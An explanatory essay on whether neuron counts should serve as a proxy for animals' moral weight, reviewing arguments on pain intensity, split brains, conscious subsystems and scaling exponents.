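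Shriver finds no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron count within a species change what animals can do. The best evidence against his conclusion comes from guppies that researchers bred for larger brains. These guppies had about 12% more neurons, and the females did better on cognitive tasks. This suggests that extra neurons can help, at least in guppies, but the breeding may also have changed other features of their brains.

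The second link, from intelligence to moral weight, is weaker. Intelligence is roughly the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and an animal could have more of it without feeling more intensely. A hedonist who accepts that a burned paw hurts a clever dog no more than a dull one has no reason to give the clever dog's pain more weight, unless intelligence affects suffering in some other way. Similarly, most people don't dismiss the pain of children or of adults with dementia because of their low test scores.

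### Whether intelligence dulls or deepens suffering

Intelligence may make suffering milder, since people can take comfort in knowing when a pain will end. Shriver cites psychological research from the 1970s on how people can use their thoughts to reduce pain. If less intelligent animals can't do this, the same injury might be worse for them.

Intelligence can also create new kinds of suffering. A person can feel humiliated, or lose trust in a friend who hurt her, but this doesn't show that a burn hurts her more than it hurts a mouse. Shriver suggests that the relationship between neuron count and suffering might change as the count rises. With very few neurons, an animal might be unable to suffer at all. Over some middle range, more neurons might make worse suffering possible, while at the top, intelligence might help an animal cope. In that case, no single exponent would fit the whole range.

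This dispute is sharpest for simple animals, which may feel only mild pain, or may feel extreme pain because they have no finer gradations. In 2025 Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, who study animal welfare, separated the range of an animal's pain, or how bad it can get, from its resolution, or how many levels the animal can distinguish. The philosopher Henry Shevlin drew a similar contrast in an unpublished draft that Shriver discusses. Suppose a simple animal has three levels of pain and a complex one has 101. On the compression account, both scales run from 0 to 100, but the simple animal's only levels are 0, 50 and 100. On the expansion account, each extra level raises the top of the scale, so the simple animal's pain runs from 0 to 2 and the complex animal's from 0 to 100.

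The expansion account would give neuron counts some support, since more neurons can represent more levels, but Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer it to compression. Even if the expansion account were right, it wouldn't justify making moral weight proportional to neuron count, because the number of levels also depends on how the brain uses its neurons. Ten neurons can represent 11 levels of pain if the level depends only on how many are firing, but 1,024 if each combination of firing and silent neurons represents a different level.

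Evolution gives some reason to doubt that simple animals feel extreme pain. A modest pain might be enough to make an insect leave a hot surface, and agony could prevent it from doing anything useful. A wide range of pain intensities is most useful to an animal that often has to choose between serious harms. But people's worst pains seem much stronger than everyday life requires. Evolution may sometimes produce stronger feelings than an animal needs, and there is no obvious reason it would do so only in large brains.

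The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues for rough equality, in work that Shriver summarises. She suggests that feelings represent how good or bad an animal's situation is for its survival and reproduction, compared with its other options. A beetle can be in the worst situation open to it, just as a person can. If both brains represent this in a similar way, the beetle's experience is as bad as the person's. The weak point is the assumption that they do, because the worst feeling a beetle can have may differ greatly in intensity from the worst a person can have.

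### Whether more neurons mean stronger feelings

On the second route, extra neurons directly make an animal's feelings more intense. People are the best subjects for testing this because they can say how much something hurts.

Studies of chronic pain most often find less volume in brain regions associated with pain. Irritable bowel syndrome, for example, is associated with a thinner cortex in some of these regions. Some other studies seem to fit the idea that more brain tissue means more intense pain. In one that Shriver describes, healthy volunteers underwent 20 minutes of painful stimulation a day for eight days, and the grey matter in several regions of their brains increased in volume. In another, people who were more sensitive to heat and cold had a thicker cortex in a region that processes touch and pain.

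Shriver concludes that there is no clear pattern. But these studies are poor evidence for either side, because brain volume isn't the same as neuron count. The volunteers are unlikely to have grown many new neurons in eight days, and their grey matter could have increased because existing cells, connections or blood vessels changed. Such changes could also explain why some patients' cortex becomes thinner.

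As a person reports more pain, brain scans usually show more activity in certain regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. But researchers couldn't simply read the level of pain from the amount of activity, because two people who both rate their pain eight out of ten can have very different scans. In 2013 the neuroscientist Tor Wager and his colleagues trained a computer program to recognise acute physical pain from scans, and it was right more than 90% of the time. The program relied on an overall pattern, in which some areas became more active and others less. Shriver adds that, when he was writing, there was no reliable way to identify pain from scans across all conditions, and no leading neuroscientist had suggested that the number of active neurons predicts how much someone hurts.

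This evidence counts against a simple rule for people, but it doesn't settle the comparison between species. Human brains differ far less from one another than from a chicken's. An effect too small to detect between two patients could still matter when one brain has 390 times as many neurons as the other. The small brain regions that intensify pleasure, known as hedonic hotspots, are about a thousand times larger in people than in rodents, according to figures on Reducing Suffering, and people have about a thousand times as many neurons. This shows that the regions have grown with the rest of the brain, but it would support neuron-count weighting only if larger hotspots also produced stronger pleasures, which nobody has established.

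Shriver also tests the idea with thought experiments, first supposing that each neuron has a little moral weight of its own, as it might if panpsychism were true. A neuron that passes on signals in a pain circuit could do the same job in a pleasure circuit, or in one that produces no feeling either way. Nothing about the neuron makes it bad or good, so Shriver sees no reason to think that adding one increases an animal's capacity for suffering or enjoyment. This shows that a neuron isn't a unit of pain, but a defender of neuron counts could say that it strengthens whichever feeling it takes part in.

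Shriver's second thought experiment addresses this reply. It starts with a small network in which one neuron makes another fire, then replaces the direct connection with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The new network responds to every input as the old one did, but if each neuron added to the strength of feeling, the new network would feel more. Shriver finds this implausible and points out that no observation of the network's behaviour could confirm it.

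Real brains contain a lot of duplication, even if evolution and early development remove useless chains of neurons. The biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven, whom Tomasik quotes, argue that larger brains repeat many of the same circuits. The copies make the senses more precise and allow more processing at once, but more precise information about a burn doesn't have to make the burn hurt more.

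Shriver's broader reason for doubting the second route is that neurons differ greatly in how much they influence one another. One incoming signal may be enough to make a neuron fire, while another raises the chance by only 10%, and others make firing less likely. A small group of neurons can therefore have a larger effect than a large group. Evolution favours animals that respond suitably to injury, and a suitable response can depend on a few neurons, on many, or on the order in which they fire.

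### Harry and Sam the Snail

Pain may matter according to how strong its signal is relative to everything else in the same brain. Tomasik illustrates this on Reducing Suffering with a man called Harry and a snail called Sam, using invented numbers. Harry is doing jumping jacks to music when 500 neurons signal pain in his knee, while his brain also produces 500 signals of enjoyment, and he wonders whether to stop. A minute later only 50 neurons are signalling pain, so he decides that his knee is fine and carries on. Sam is moving towards an object that arouses him sexually, and his nervous system produces five signals of enjoyment. When he reaches it, an experimenter gives him a shock that sets off 50 pain signals, and he recoils at once.

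In Tomasik's example, Harry and Sam both end up with 50 pain signals. Harry barely notices his ache, but Sam's pain signals outnumber his pleasure signals by ten to one, and Tomasik imagines him describing his shock as among his most painful recent experiences. If the number of pain signals determined how much they suffered, Sam's shock would be no worse than Harry's ache.

The philosopher Carl Shulman replied that Harry could make almost the same choices if all his pleasures and pains became ten times weaker. He would lose some fine distinctions, and his smallest pains might disappear. But he would remember his earlier experiences and say that they had been stronger and had mattered more. If he is right, more matters than the balance between pleasure and pain, which would have stayed the same.

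Tomasik answered that Harry would be comparing his new feelings with his own old ones. If Sam could talk and his feelings became ten times weaker, he would say the same thing. The comparison shows that Harry feels less than he used to, but not that he ever felt more than Sam.

Both points seem right. Shulman's example is a good reason not to measure suffering by the balance of signals alone. A man with a faint ache in a silent room may have nothing pleasant to set against it, but the ache is still faint. The relative view is more plausible if we compare a signal with the strongest one the same brain can produce. Fifty signals might be close to Sam's limit and far below Harry's. But we can conclude from this that Sam's pain is terrible only if we assume that every animal's strongest signal feels equally bad, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Sam's recoil shows that he would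 rather avoid the shock than have the object, but not how much the shock hurts.

### Abilities that need a minimum number of neurons

Shriver finds the third route the hardest to deny. Every mental ability needs some neurons. To feel pain, an animal presumably has to represent where it is injured and how badly, and connect this to what it does next. An animal with too few neurons couldn't do this. Neuron count might therefore indicate how many morally relevant abilities an animal has.

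Bees are the main problem for this idea, because they can do things that many scientists thought required a large brain. In 2020 researchers from Chittka's group in London tested whether bumblebees could recognise by touch an object they had only seen. The bees first learned, by sight alone, that one shape, either a cube or a sphere, came with sugar water and the other with something bitter. When they could only feel the shapes in the dark, they spent more time on the one that had come with sugar. Other bees did the reverse, learning by touch in the dark and then choosing by sight. This suggests that a bee can store information about shape in a form that more than one sense can use.

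Two years later, members of the same group gave 45 bumblebees a clear path to food, with small wooden balls off to the sides. Many of the bees left the path to roll the balls, although they got nothing for it, and one did so 117 times. In another test, bees spent time in two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. When the researchers later removed the balls and let the bees choose, they preferred the colour of the chamber where the balls had been. This second result bears more directly on welfare because it suggests that the bees found rolling balls rewarding. They may still have followed an instinct to handle objects and felt nothing.

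A bumblebee has roughly as many neurons as a honeybee, so about a million seem to be enough for both tasks. However, Chittka and Niven note that computer models of neural networks can do some apparently sophisticated things, such as distinguishing numbers of objects, with very few neurons. The bee experiments therefore weaken the link between neuron count and ability, but perhaps also the link between ability and a rich inner life.

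In response to the third route, Shriver argues that if certain abilities matter, researchers should test for them directly. Candidates include recognising oneself in a mirror, linking two events separated by a gap in time, and reversal learning, in which an animal learns that one option brings a reward and then has to switch when the reward moves to the other. Neuron count doesn't reliably predict success on such tests. The cleaner wrasse, which has about 20 million neurons, reacted to its own reflection in a way that dogs, which have two or three billion, generally don't.

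A reader of Shriver's summary for Rethink Priorities objected that most species have never taken these tests, while neuron counts are fairly easy to find for almost all of them. An economist who wants to include animals in a cost-benefit analysis needs a figure for every species. This practical point is fair but weaker than it looks, because the animals without a direct count include cattle and most large farmed fish.

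### One measure among several

Shriver concludes that we shouldn't use neuron counts as "a sole proxy for moral weight", but that we can't dismiss them entirely. He recommends using them as "a weighted contributor, one among many", in an overall estimate that also depends on whether a species has capacities relevant to welfare.

Shriver thinks that weighting animals by neuron count would be better than ignoring them, as most economic analysis does. In his example, we can raise the welfare of either ten people or 5,000 chickens by two points on a ten-point scale. The people gain 20 points in total. The chickens gain 10,000, which a neuron-count weight of 1/390 reduces to about 26, so helping the chickens does slightly more good. Shriver gives the chickens' total as about 13 and therefore favours the people, but this is an arithmetical error. An economist who gave chickens no weight would help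 the ten people even if the alternative were to help a billion chickens.

Shriver acknowledges that being better than nothing is a low standard, which almost any positive weight for animals would meet. He is also wary of arguing that neuron counts must be useful because they match common opinion about which animals matter most. A ranking by cuteness would also put chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp.

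The reason for keeping neuron count in the overall estimate is less clear. Shriver says in his summary that the three strongest arguments for using it as a proxy all fail. His remaining reason is that it is probably some evidence of how much information a brain can process. But learning, memory and flexible behaviour are evidence of that too. If an estimate already includes them, adding neuron count may count the abilities of large-brained animals twice, unless the extra neurons contribute to welfare in some way that the tests miss.

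## Whether a larger brain contains more experience

Extra neurons might add to an animal's welfare without making any of its feelings stronger. When two people have equally bad headaches, there is twice as much pain as if only one did, although neither person hurts more. A large brain might resemble several small ones in this way and contain more experience at any moment. A unitarian could then give a cow more weight than a chicken even if the two animals' worst pains were equally intense.

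### Mouse and Mouse+

Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours compared an ordinary mouse with an imaginary animal, Mouse+. The brain of Mouse+ contains everything in the mouse's brain and a lot of extra machinery, so it can do everything the mouse can and much more. Wiblin suggested that the extra features should perhaps count for something.

If the added experiences count, Mouse+ has more moral weight than the mouse, but the comparison doesn't show how much more, so it is consistent with any scaling exponent above zero. A hedonist could deny that they count, because sharper eyesight adds nothing to an animal's welfare unless the animal enjoys or minds what it sees. Some additions might even make pain easier to bear. Few real pairs of species fit the example, since a cow's brain is not a chicken's brain with parts added.

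The philosopher Peter Vallentyne argued in 2005 that people presumably have a much greater capacity for pleasure and pain than mice, because they have more of the relevant neurons, neurotransmitters and receptors. Counting only the relevant neurons is better than counting all of them, since it leaves out those that have nothing to do with feeling. But extra neurons of the relevant kind could make a pain stronger, help the animal locate it, or produce more pain at once, and a count doesn't distinguish between these. Tomasik (2009) noted in *Sentience and brain size* that the brain devotes far more neurons to the hands than to other parts of the body. He found his sense of touch much more refined on his hands than on his back, and somewhat more intense. Neither difference shows that a burned palm contains more pain than an equally intense burn on the back.

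### Dividing a brain

Suppose a surgeon moves half of a woman's brain into a body without a brain, then rewires both halves so that each can support an ordinary life. There are now two people, each with half of her neurons. Each would get a vote, and most of us would think that together they deserve more concern than the woman did before the operation.

If surgery alone can't create moral weight, the woman already had as much weight as the two people have together. If we could keep dividing brains in this way, it would also follow that weight is proportional to brain size. But there could instead be more to care about now because the operation created a second subject. Tomasik said in a 2012 note that he might accept this, since there is no conservation law for consciousness as there is for mass and energy. This answer seems better, because pregnancy also turns matter into a new subject,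 and we don't conclude that the food the mother ate had the moral weight of a baby.

Shulman's version runs in the opposite direction. If we gradually connected several people's brains until they formed a single mind, he thinks the combined mind should matter at least as much as the separate people did. This version is harder to dismiss because the people keep all their neurons and gain new connections. Still, if their separate headaches become one, a hedonist could say there is now less pain.

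The nearest real case is a split-brain patient, someone whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut. *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* describes an experiment in which researchers show such a patient the word "keyring" so that "key" reaches only the right half of the brain and "ring" only the left. The patient's left hand picks out a key and the right hand picks out a ring, but neither picks out a keyring. The patient reports having seen only "ring".

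In the discussion of *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* (2020), Schukraft, its author, said it was not implausible to give split-brain patients twice the usual moral weight, because they may contain two subjects. A reader asked what would follow if the surgeon cut only 1%, 50% or 99% of the fibres between the hemispheres. Schukraft thought that research could show how much cutting it takes to produce two subjects. This assumes a definite number of subjects at every stage, which the reader doubted.

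Joe Gottlieb, writing for Rethink Priorities, is more sceptical. He puts the probability that a split-brain patient contains more than one subject at 0.1 or less. The two halves of the brain fail to share information for speech and action, but their experiences might still belong to one point of view. If so, the operation creates no extra subject, and there is no extra weight to explain. Even at a probability of 0.1, the expected number of subjects is only 1.1.

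### The insulator in the wire

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) examined a simpler case of one mind becoming two. He assumed that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and asked how many experiences there are when two computers, or two brains, are in exactly the same state.

He argues that two brains in the same state have two experiences. If they had only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state almost certainly does exist elsewhere, so nobody could ever cause any pain. The same view would undermine scientific evidence. Among countless observers, a few misread the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 3.1 kelvin, while nearly all correctly read it as 2.7.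 If identical experiences counted only once, the mistaken readings would be as common as the correct ones, and a reading of 2.7 would not be evidence of the true temperature.

Bostrom then turned one computer into two in stages:

1. A copper wire carries current as the program runs.
2. We imagine a flat surface running lengthwise through the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the wire along that surface.
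4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves of the wire apart.

If we do this to every component, we end up with two complete computers running the same program, and with two experiences instead of one.

Some people see this as an argument that a larger brain contains more experience. Since no current was crossing the surface, sliding in the insulation doesn't seem to change anything important. If it doesn't increase the amount of experience, each half must already have had half the total, and a computer with thick wires must have more experience than one with thin wires. The writer Paul Almond similarly concluded that a computer running a mind has more value the more redundant material it contains.

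Bostrom disagreed, because the insulation changes what would happen if something went wrong. Before step 3, if the upper half of the wire had been blocked, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. After step 3, each half works independently and could process different information, so one mind becomes two at that step. The thickness of the wires therefore doesn't matter, because a thick wire does the work of one wire until somebody divides it.

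He reached the same conclusion about spare parts. Suppose every component of a computer has a twin, and the signals from each pair merge before reaching the next pair. The computer has twice as many parts but still only one experience, because each component is too simple to have an experience and no larger section works independently of its twin. If the signals merge less often, the independent sections get longer and eventually become complex enough to duplicate fragments of the experience.

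Chittka and Niven describe repeated circuits in large brains. Where these circuits pool their results, they resemble Bostrom's paired components, and on his view they wouldn't add any experience. A brain with twice as many neurons would contain twice as much experience only if its extra neurons formed a system complex and independent enough to be conscious.

### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom claims that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. A computer whose components give the correct output only 99% of the time could, by luck, complete a run without any mistakes. It would then go through exactly the same states as a reliable computer. If the outputs had been completely random, the same sequence would have been a coincidence, and the computer wouldn't really have run the program. So the experience must disappear somewhere between perfect reliability and pure chance.

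The experience can't disappear piece by piece, because all the components are equally unreliable. Bostrom also thought it implausible that the whole experience vanishes at an exact level of reliability. He concluded that the amount of experience falls gradually, so a run might produce 0.85 of an experience. This would feel exactly the same as a full experience, with red just as vivid and pain just as intense. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

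Moral weight could vary continuously in this way, but the fraction depends on how reliable and well separated the components are, not on how many there are. A perfectly reliable, undivided computer has exactly one experience of each kind, whether it has a million components or a billion. Bostrom also allowed that in the intermediate cases it may instead be indeterminate whether the program has run. He didn't think different animals were clear examples of fractional experience, because their experiences also differ in what they are like.

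### Minds inside a brain

A large brain could still contain many minds if some of its parts were independent enough to have experiences of their own. These would be conscious subsystems, whose experiences the whole animal can't report or access. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, give an argument for them with two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
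2. If a part would be conscious in isolation, it is also conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

It follows that some parts of brains are conscious.

A 1978 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block offers some support for the second premise. Each of the billion people then living in China gets a two-way radio and follows simple rules, so that together they control an artificial body for an hour as a brain would. Functionalism holds that something is a mental state because of the role it plays in a larger system, so it seems to imply that the whole arrangement has a mind. Block thought this was absurd and rejected functionalism. But anyone who accepts the implication must also accept that one mind can be made of others, since the people holding the radios remain conscious. Some philosophers rule this out by adding a principle that no conscious system can contain another.

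Shulman defends something like the first premise by comparing human brains with insect brains. Some evidence suggests that insects are conscious, and some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. He thinks human brains contain many subsystems at least as complex and capable as an insect's brain. If the insect might be conscious, it seems arbitrary to be certain that none of those subsystems is. St. Jules makes a similar point about global workspace theory. Information can reach every part of one subsystem without reaching the rest of the brain, and the theory has to explain why this local broadcasting isn't enough for consciousness.

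### The arithmetic

Even people who doubt the argument may have to take it seriously if they try to maximise expected welfare. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, and k the number of conscious subsystems a brain has if it is. If the hypothesis is false, the brain has one subject. Then

expected number of subjects = p·k + (1 − p)

Suppose there is one subsystem for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken's brain. A human brain would then have about 400 subsystems, and a chicken's would have one. If we give each premise a probability of 0.2, then p is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17.

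Fischer and colleagues also consider subsystems of 10,000 neurons, which would give a human brain up to 8.6 million and a chicken's up to 22,000. This requires a third probability, that such small subsystems are conscious if the premises are true. The table shows the results when all the probabilities are 0.05 and when they are all 0.2.

| Neurons per subsystem | Probabilities multiplied | Expected subjects, human | Expected subjects, chicken |
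|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.2 × 0.2 | 17 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 1,076 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 68,801 | 177 |

In the last row, the human number is about 389 times the chicken's, which is almost exactly the ratio of their neuron counts. The probabilities hardly affect this ratio, because they reduce both numbers by the same factor. If we gave the hypothesis only one chance in a thousand, the expected numbers would be about 8,601 and 23, a ratio of 374. Someone who is almost sure there are no conscious subsystems could therefore end up weighting animals nearly in proportion to neuron count.

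One reason to doubt the calculation is that it counts every subsystem as much as the animal's main subject. On that assumption, a person who tells a doctor about a pain is one subject among millions, and the treatment matters mostly for its effects on the others. Fischer and colleagues doubt that we could avoid this by supposing that the subsystems' feelings are weak. For the main subject to account for most of the feeling in a human brain, feelings in 10,000-neuron subsystems would have to be more than 8.6 million times weaker than the main subject's, and they know of no theory that supports such a large difference.

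### Whether parts of a brain would suffer

Schukraft objected to arguments of this kind on the grounds that a large brain is not a collection of small brains. A fruit fly's brain guides a whole animal that has to find food, avoid danger and mate. A group of human neurons of the same size might only help detect movement in one part of the visual field. It also receives different signals, sends its output to different places, and evolved to contribute to the behaviour of a person.

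Fischer and colleagues conclude that functionalism doesn't support the first premise. On standard versions of the view, a state is conscious because of how it relates to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour, so having many neurons isn't enough. They think some functions needed for consciousness or for good and bad feelings, perhaps including selective attention, are very unlikely to occur thousands of times in one brain. A larger brain could use its extra neurons to perform the same function more precisely.

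Someone who thinks brains can contain conscious subsystems can reply that a group of neurons needn't work exactly like a fly's brain to be conscious, since crows and octopuses are probably both conscious even though their brains are organised very differently. A human brain may contain many conscious subsystems if a little local broadcasting is enough for consciousness, but it probably contains only one subject if consciousness requires something that coordinates a whole animal.

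Theories of consciousness don't settle whether a larger brain contains more experience, because most of the evidence for them comes from people who can say what they experience. Fischer and colleagues warn against assuming that any brain process that accompanies consciousness in people would be conscious wherever it occurs. Chickens can't describe their experiences, but their behaviour provides separate evidence that they are conscious, while a patch of cortex has no behaviour of its own to provide such evidence.

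An octopus's arm is a candidate for a conscious subsystem. After amputation, it can still grasp things and will move away from a pinprick. But people with complete spinal injuries also withdraw their legs from harmful stimuli that they can't feel. In an intact octopus, the central brain processes signals of injury, so the octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm itself feeling it. Gottlieb puts the probability that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects, one for its brain and one for each arm, at no more than 0.025. At that upper limit, assuming nine subjects in that case and one otherwise, the expected number is 1.2.

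Even if a brain's subsystems can suffer, they don't necessarily suffer whenever the animal does. Tomasik imagines a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any given time. A punch in the face makes another 100,000 suffer, so counting all million would exaggerate the harm tenfold. However, if a punch also affected a tenth of the parts of a chicken's brain, the ratio between human and chicken would stay the same. The objection weakens neuron-count weighting only if injuries affect a larger share of a small brain. That is plausible for insects, but nobody has measured it.

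If the parts' feelings had no connection with the animal's, we could not tell whether an injury to the animal made its parts better or worse off. The possible gains and losses would then cancel out in expectation, and we could ignore the parts' welfare. Counting subsystems' feelings also gives odd results within a single life. Grief seems to depend on complex representations, and a brain probably has few of these at a time. If simple pains occurred in thousands of subsystems at once and grief in only one, a stubbed toe could be worse than a bereavement, unless each subsystem's pain was tiny.

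The hypothesis is also a poor reason for neglecting small animals. If 10,000 neurons inside a human brain can be conscious, an insect with 10,000 neurons is more likely to be conscious too, and perhaps so are the mites on human skin. People therefore can't consistently assume a low bar for consciousness when they count minds in the human brain and a high one when they consider insects. This doesn't count against the neuron-count formula, which already gives small animals some weight.

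Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now. They think its probability is very low, and that arguments of this kind could easily shift it up or down. Someone could also invent a theory on which small brains feel the most intense pain because they cannot reduce it. Maximising expected welfare would then mean switching between opposite policies whenever one speculative theory or the other became slightly more convincing.

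### The size of an experience

Shulman's view may not require hidden subjects. He has suggested that each edge or colour the brain detects might add a little to a person's visual experience. A human and a fly would each be a single subject, but the human's experience would have far more components, like a picture with more pixels. Fischer and colleagues reply that a hedonist should count only the components that feel good or bad, and they expect these to be few.

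Trammell (2024), in *Experience size*, develops the related idea that an experience has a size as well as an intensity. When we open a closed eye, our view seems to get wider, though it doesn't double because the two eyes' views overlap. The things we could already see don't become smaller to make room. Someone who has just lost an arm, and whose brain hasn't yet adapted, has a smaller range of bodily sensations.

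The size of an experience would matter for welfare because two equally intense aches, one in each arm, are worse than one. If we considered only intensity, feeling miserable from head to toe might be equally bad for a person and a fly. Trammell thinks the person's misery could still be worse overall, because a larger experience can contain more misery. Someone who is both a hedonist and a unitarian can accept this, since it is a claim about how much bad feeling there is.

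This idea leads Trammell to disagree sharply with Bob Fischer about split-brain patients. Suppose that each half of the brain is a separate subject, and we put the patient in an ice bath. According to Trammell, Fischer thinks each subject has perhaps 99% of the original person's capacity for welfare, which would make the bath about 1.98 times as bad as for someone with an intact brain. Trammell thinks each subject's experience is only about half as large, so the bath is about 0.99 times as bad. If we use the neuron-count formula to describe the effect of halving a brain, Fischer's figure corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.01 and Trammell's to about 1.01.

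Trammell finds it suspicious that cutting a brain in two could nearly double its capacity for welfare, even though cutting it into enough pieces would leave a worthless pile of neurons. But many things behave like this. A gardener can divide a large clump of irises into several healthy plants, while chopping it finely leaves only compost. Trammell himself thinks moral weight probably rises faster than neuron count. One of his reasons is that most people care much less about insects than about birds, but he admits that this may just be a bias towards minds like our own.

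St. Jules doubts that bad feelings are spread out in the way Trammell's argument requires. We feel a pain in a particular place, but its unpleasantness may be a separate response with no location. Similar parts of the brain are active during physical pain, empathy for someone else's pain, and feelings of rejection, which may have no location. Trammell replies that pain can plainly be worse in one hand than in the other, and that animals benefit from feeling which part of their body hurts. St. Jules thinks attention could provide this benefit by directing the animal to the injured part.

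Attention could also limit how much size matters. If we can attend to only part of our bodies at a time, an ice bath might take up all our attention before it covers us completely, and putting the last arm in would then make little difference. Trammell thinks he would still mind putting it in.

Another reader objected that the view seems to give deaf people less capacity for welfare than hearing people. Trammell answers that the brain adapts to the loss of a sense, and that deaf people's other experiences may be so much richer that their overall capacity tends to be greater. This may be true, but then each person's capacity depends on how well their brain has adapted, and someone who had just gone deaf could still have a smaller one.

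Even if experiences differ in size, neuron count may be a poor guide to the difference. In Trammell's sense, seeing more of one's surroundings makes an experience larger, but seeing the same surroundings in more detail does not. A chicken has an eye on each side of its head and sees more of its surroundings at once than a person does, though it has about 1/390 as many neurons.

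## How steeply weight should rise with neuron count

Even if extra neurons add moral weight, whether by making feelings stronger or by making experiences larger, the smooth view doesn't specify how much they add. Under the formula weight = (n / n_human)^a, a honeybee could count for more than a tenth of a person or for less than a billionth, depending on the exponent a. The table uses 86 billion neurons for a human, 221 million for a chicken and 950,000 for a honeybee.

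| Exponent a | Chicken | Honeybee | Honeybees equal to one chicken | Increase in neurons that multiplies weight by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 2.8 | 209,000-fold |
| 0.4 | 1/11 | 1/96 | 8.8 | 320-fold |
| 0.5 | 1/20 | 1/300 | 15 | 100-fold |
| 1 | 1/390 | 1/91,000 | 230 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 1/150,000 | 1/8.2 billion | 54,000 | 3.2-fold |

The exponent is roughly the percentage by which weight rises when neuron count rises by 1%. Adding 0.1 to it divides a chicken's weight by 1.8 and a honeybee's by 3.1, so the choice matters most for animals with the fewest neurons. A higher exponent also raises the weight of the few animals that have more neurons than people do. An elephant counts for 1.2 people at an exponent of 0.188 and for about nine at an exponent of 2.

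In *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, Shriver notes that people generally assume moral weight rises linearly with neuron count, which means an exponent of 1. That is the simplest choice, but the view that weight rises continuously with neuron count gives no reason to prefer it.

The smooth view gives a reason to avoid very low exponents. At an exponent of 0.188, an animal with a single neuron would have about 1/114 of a person's moral weight, so that neuron would add as much weight as four billion extra neurons would add to a human brain. At an exponent of 0, the first neuron would add all the weight, which is the kind of jump the smooth view was meant to rule out.

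### Many small brains or one large one

Suppose we divide N neurons equally among k brains. Each brain has N/k neurons, so their total weight is

k × (N / (k × n_human))^a = k^(1−a) × (N / n_human)^a

If a brain's moral weight is proportional to its neuron count raised to the power a, dividing the neurons of one large brain equally among k small brains multiplies their total weight by k^(1−a). If a is below 1, the small brains together outweigh the large one. If a is 1, only the total number of neurons matters. If a is above 1, the large brain outweighs the small ones.

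About 389 chickens have as many neurons as one person. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count raised to a power, those chickens together count for about 20 people when the exponent is 0.5, one person when it is 1, and 1/389 of a person when it is 2.

The exponent can therefore change whether people or farmed animals have more weight in total. Reason reports MacAskill's count, in which human neurons outnumber those of all farmed animals by about 30 to 1, so at an exponent of 1 humanity has about 30 times their weight. Vasco Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, gives figures for cattle, chickens and farmed fish, shrimps and insects that put the ratio at about 53 to 1, though he leaves out pigs and sheep. If we apply the formula to his populations, these animals have about 0.5 times humanity's total weight at an exponent of 0.5, 1.2 times at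 0.4, and 8.6 times at 0.188. Lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to give them more total weight than humanity.

Even an exponent of 1 favours large animals less than one might expect. *Small animals have enormous brains for their size* points out that small fish and ants have far more neurons per kilogram of body than people do. At that exponent, a tonne of ants would therefore have more moral weight than a tonne of people. Grilo calculates that the welfare of soil animals, such as ants and mites, exceeds humanity's in absolute size at every exponent up to 1.24.

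An exponent below 1 can't apply all the way down to single neurons. At 0.5, separating a human brain into 86 billion isolated neurons would multiply its weight by about 293,000, although nothing would be left that could feel. Somewhere near the bottom of the scale, weight has to fall faster than neuron count, or fall to zero at a cutoff. A curve that does the first is

weight = n² / (n² + c²)

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10 million neurons. Doubling an animal's neuron count nearly quadruples its weight when the count is well below c, as with an exponent of 2, but adds almost nothing when the count is well above c, as with an exponent of 0. A honeybee has a weight of about 1/110, while chickens and people both have a weight of almost exactly 1. This curve is as smooth as the power formula, but no single exponent describes it.

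### Why small brains might count for more per neuron

Tomasik suggests raising neuron count to an exponent between 0 and 1, and finds 2/5 plausible. A person has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that a person matters at most 100 times as much, and 100,000^(2/5) is 100. Since he says "at most", 2/5 is the highest exponent that fits his intuition. Someone who felt that a person matters 10,000 times as much would get 4/5 by the same method.

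He also gives reasons to think that small brains do more with each neuron. A large brain uses many neurons for things that have little to do with pain, such as running a large body or recognising faces, so the share of neurons involved in pain may be larger in bees than in people. This probably isn't enough to justify an exponent of 2/5, though it could make a difference. A person has about 91,000 times as many neurons as a bee. If the bee's share were ten times the human share, a person would have about 9,000 times as many pain neurons, and weighting animals in proportion to their pain neurons would be about the same as using an exponent of 0.8 on the whole brain. To reach 2/5, the bee's share would have to be about 940 times the human share. If a tenth of a bee's neurons were involved in pain, only about 9 million of a person's 86 billion could be, which seems far too few.

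Tomasik's argument from efficiency could justify a larger correction. A bee's abilities had to fit into a tiny brain that uses little energy, while human brains had room for bulkier arrangements. He compares this to the difference between the software in a hearing aid and an operating system on a supercomputer. If both run the same procedure for processing sound, the supercomputer may carry out many more instructions. Someone who cares how many times a pain process runs, rather than how many steps it takes, would give the bee more weight than its neuron count suggests. Nobody knows how large this correction should be, because nobody has identified a pain process in both species and compared how many neurons each needs.

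His last comparison is with companies. One employee can affect the success of a start-up more than that of a large corporation, and a single neuron may likewise matter more in a small brain. This supports an exponent below 1, but it is equally compatible with 0.9 and 0.2.

### One injury and a whole life

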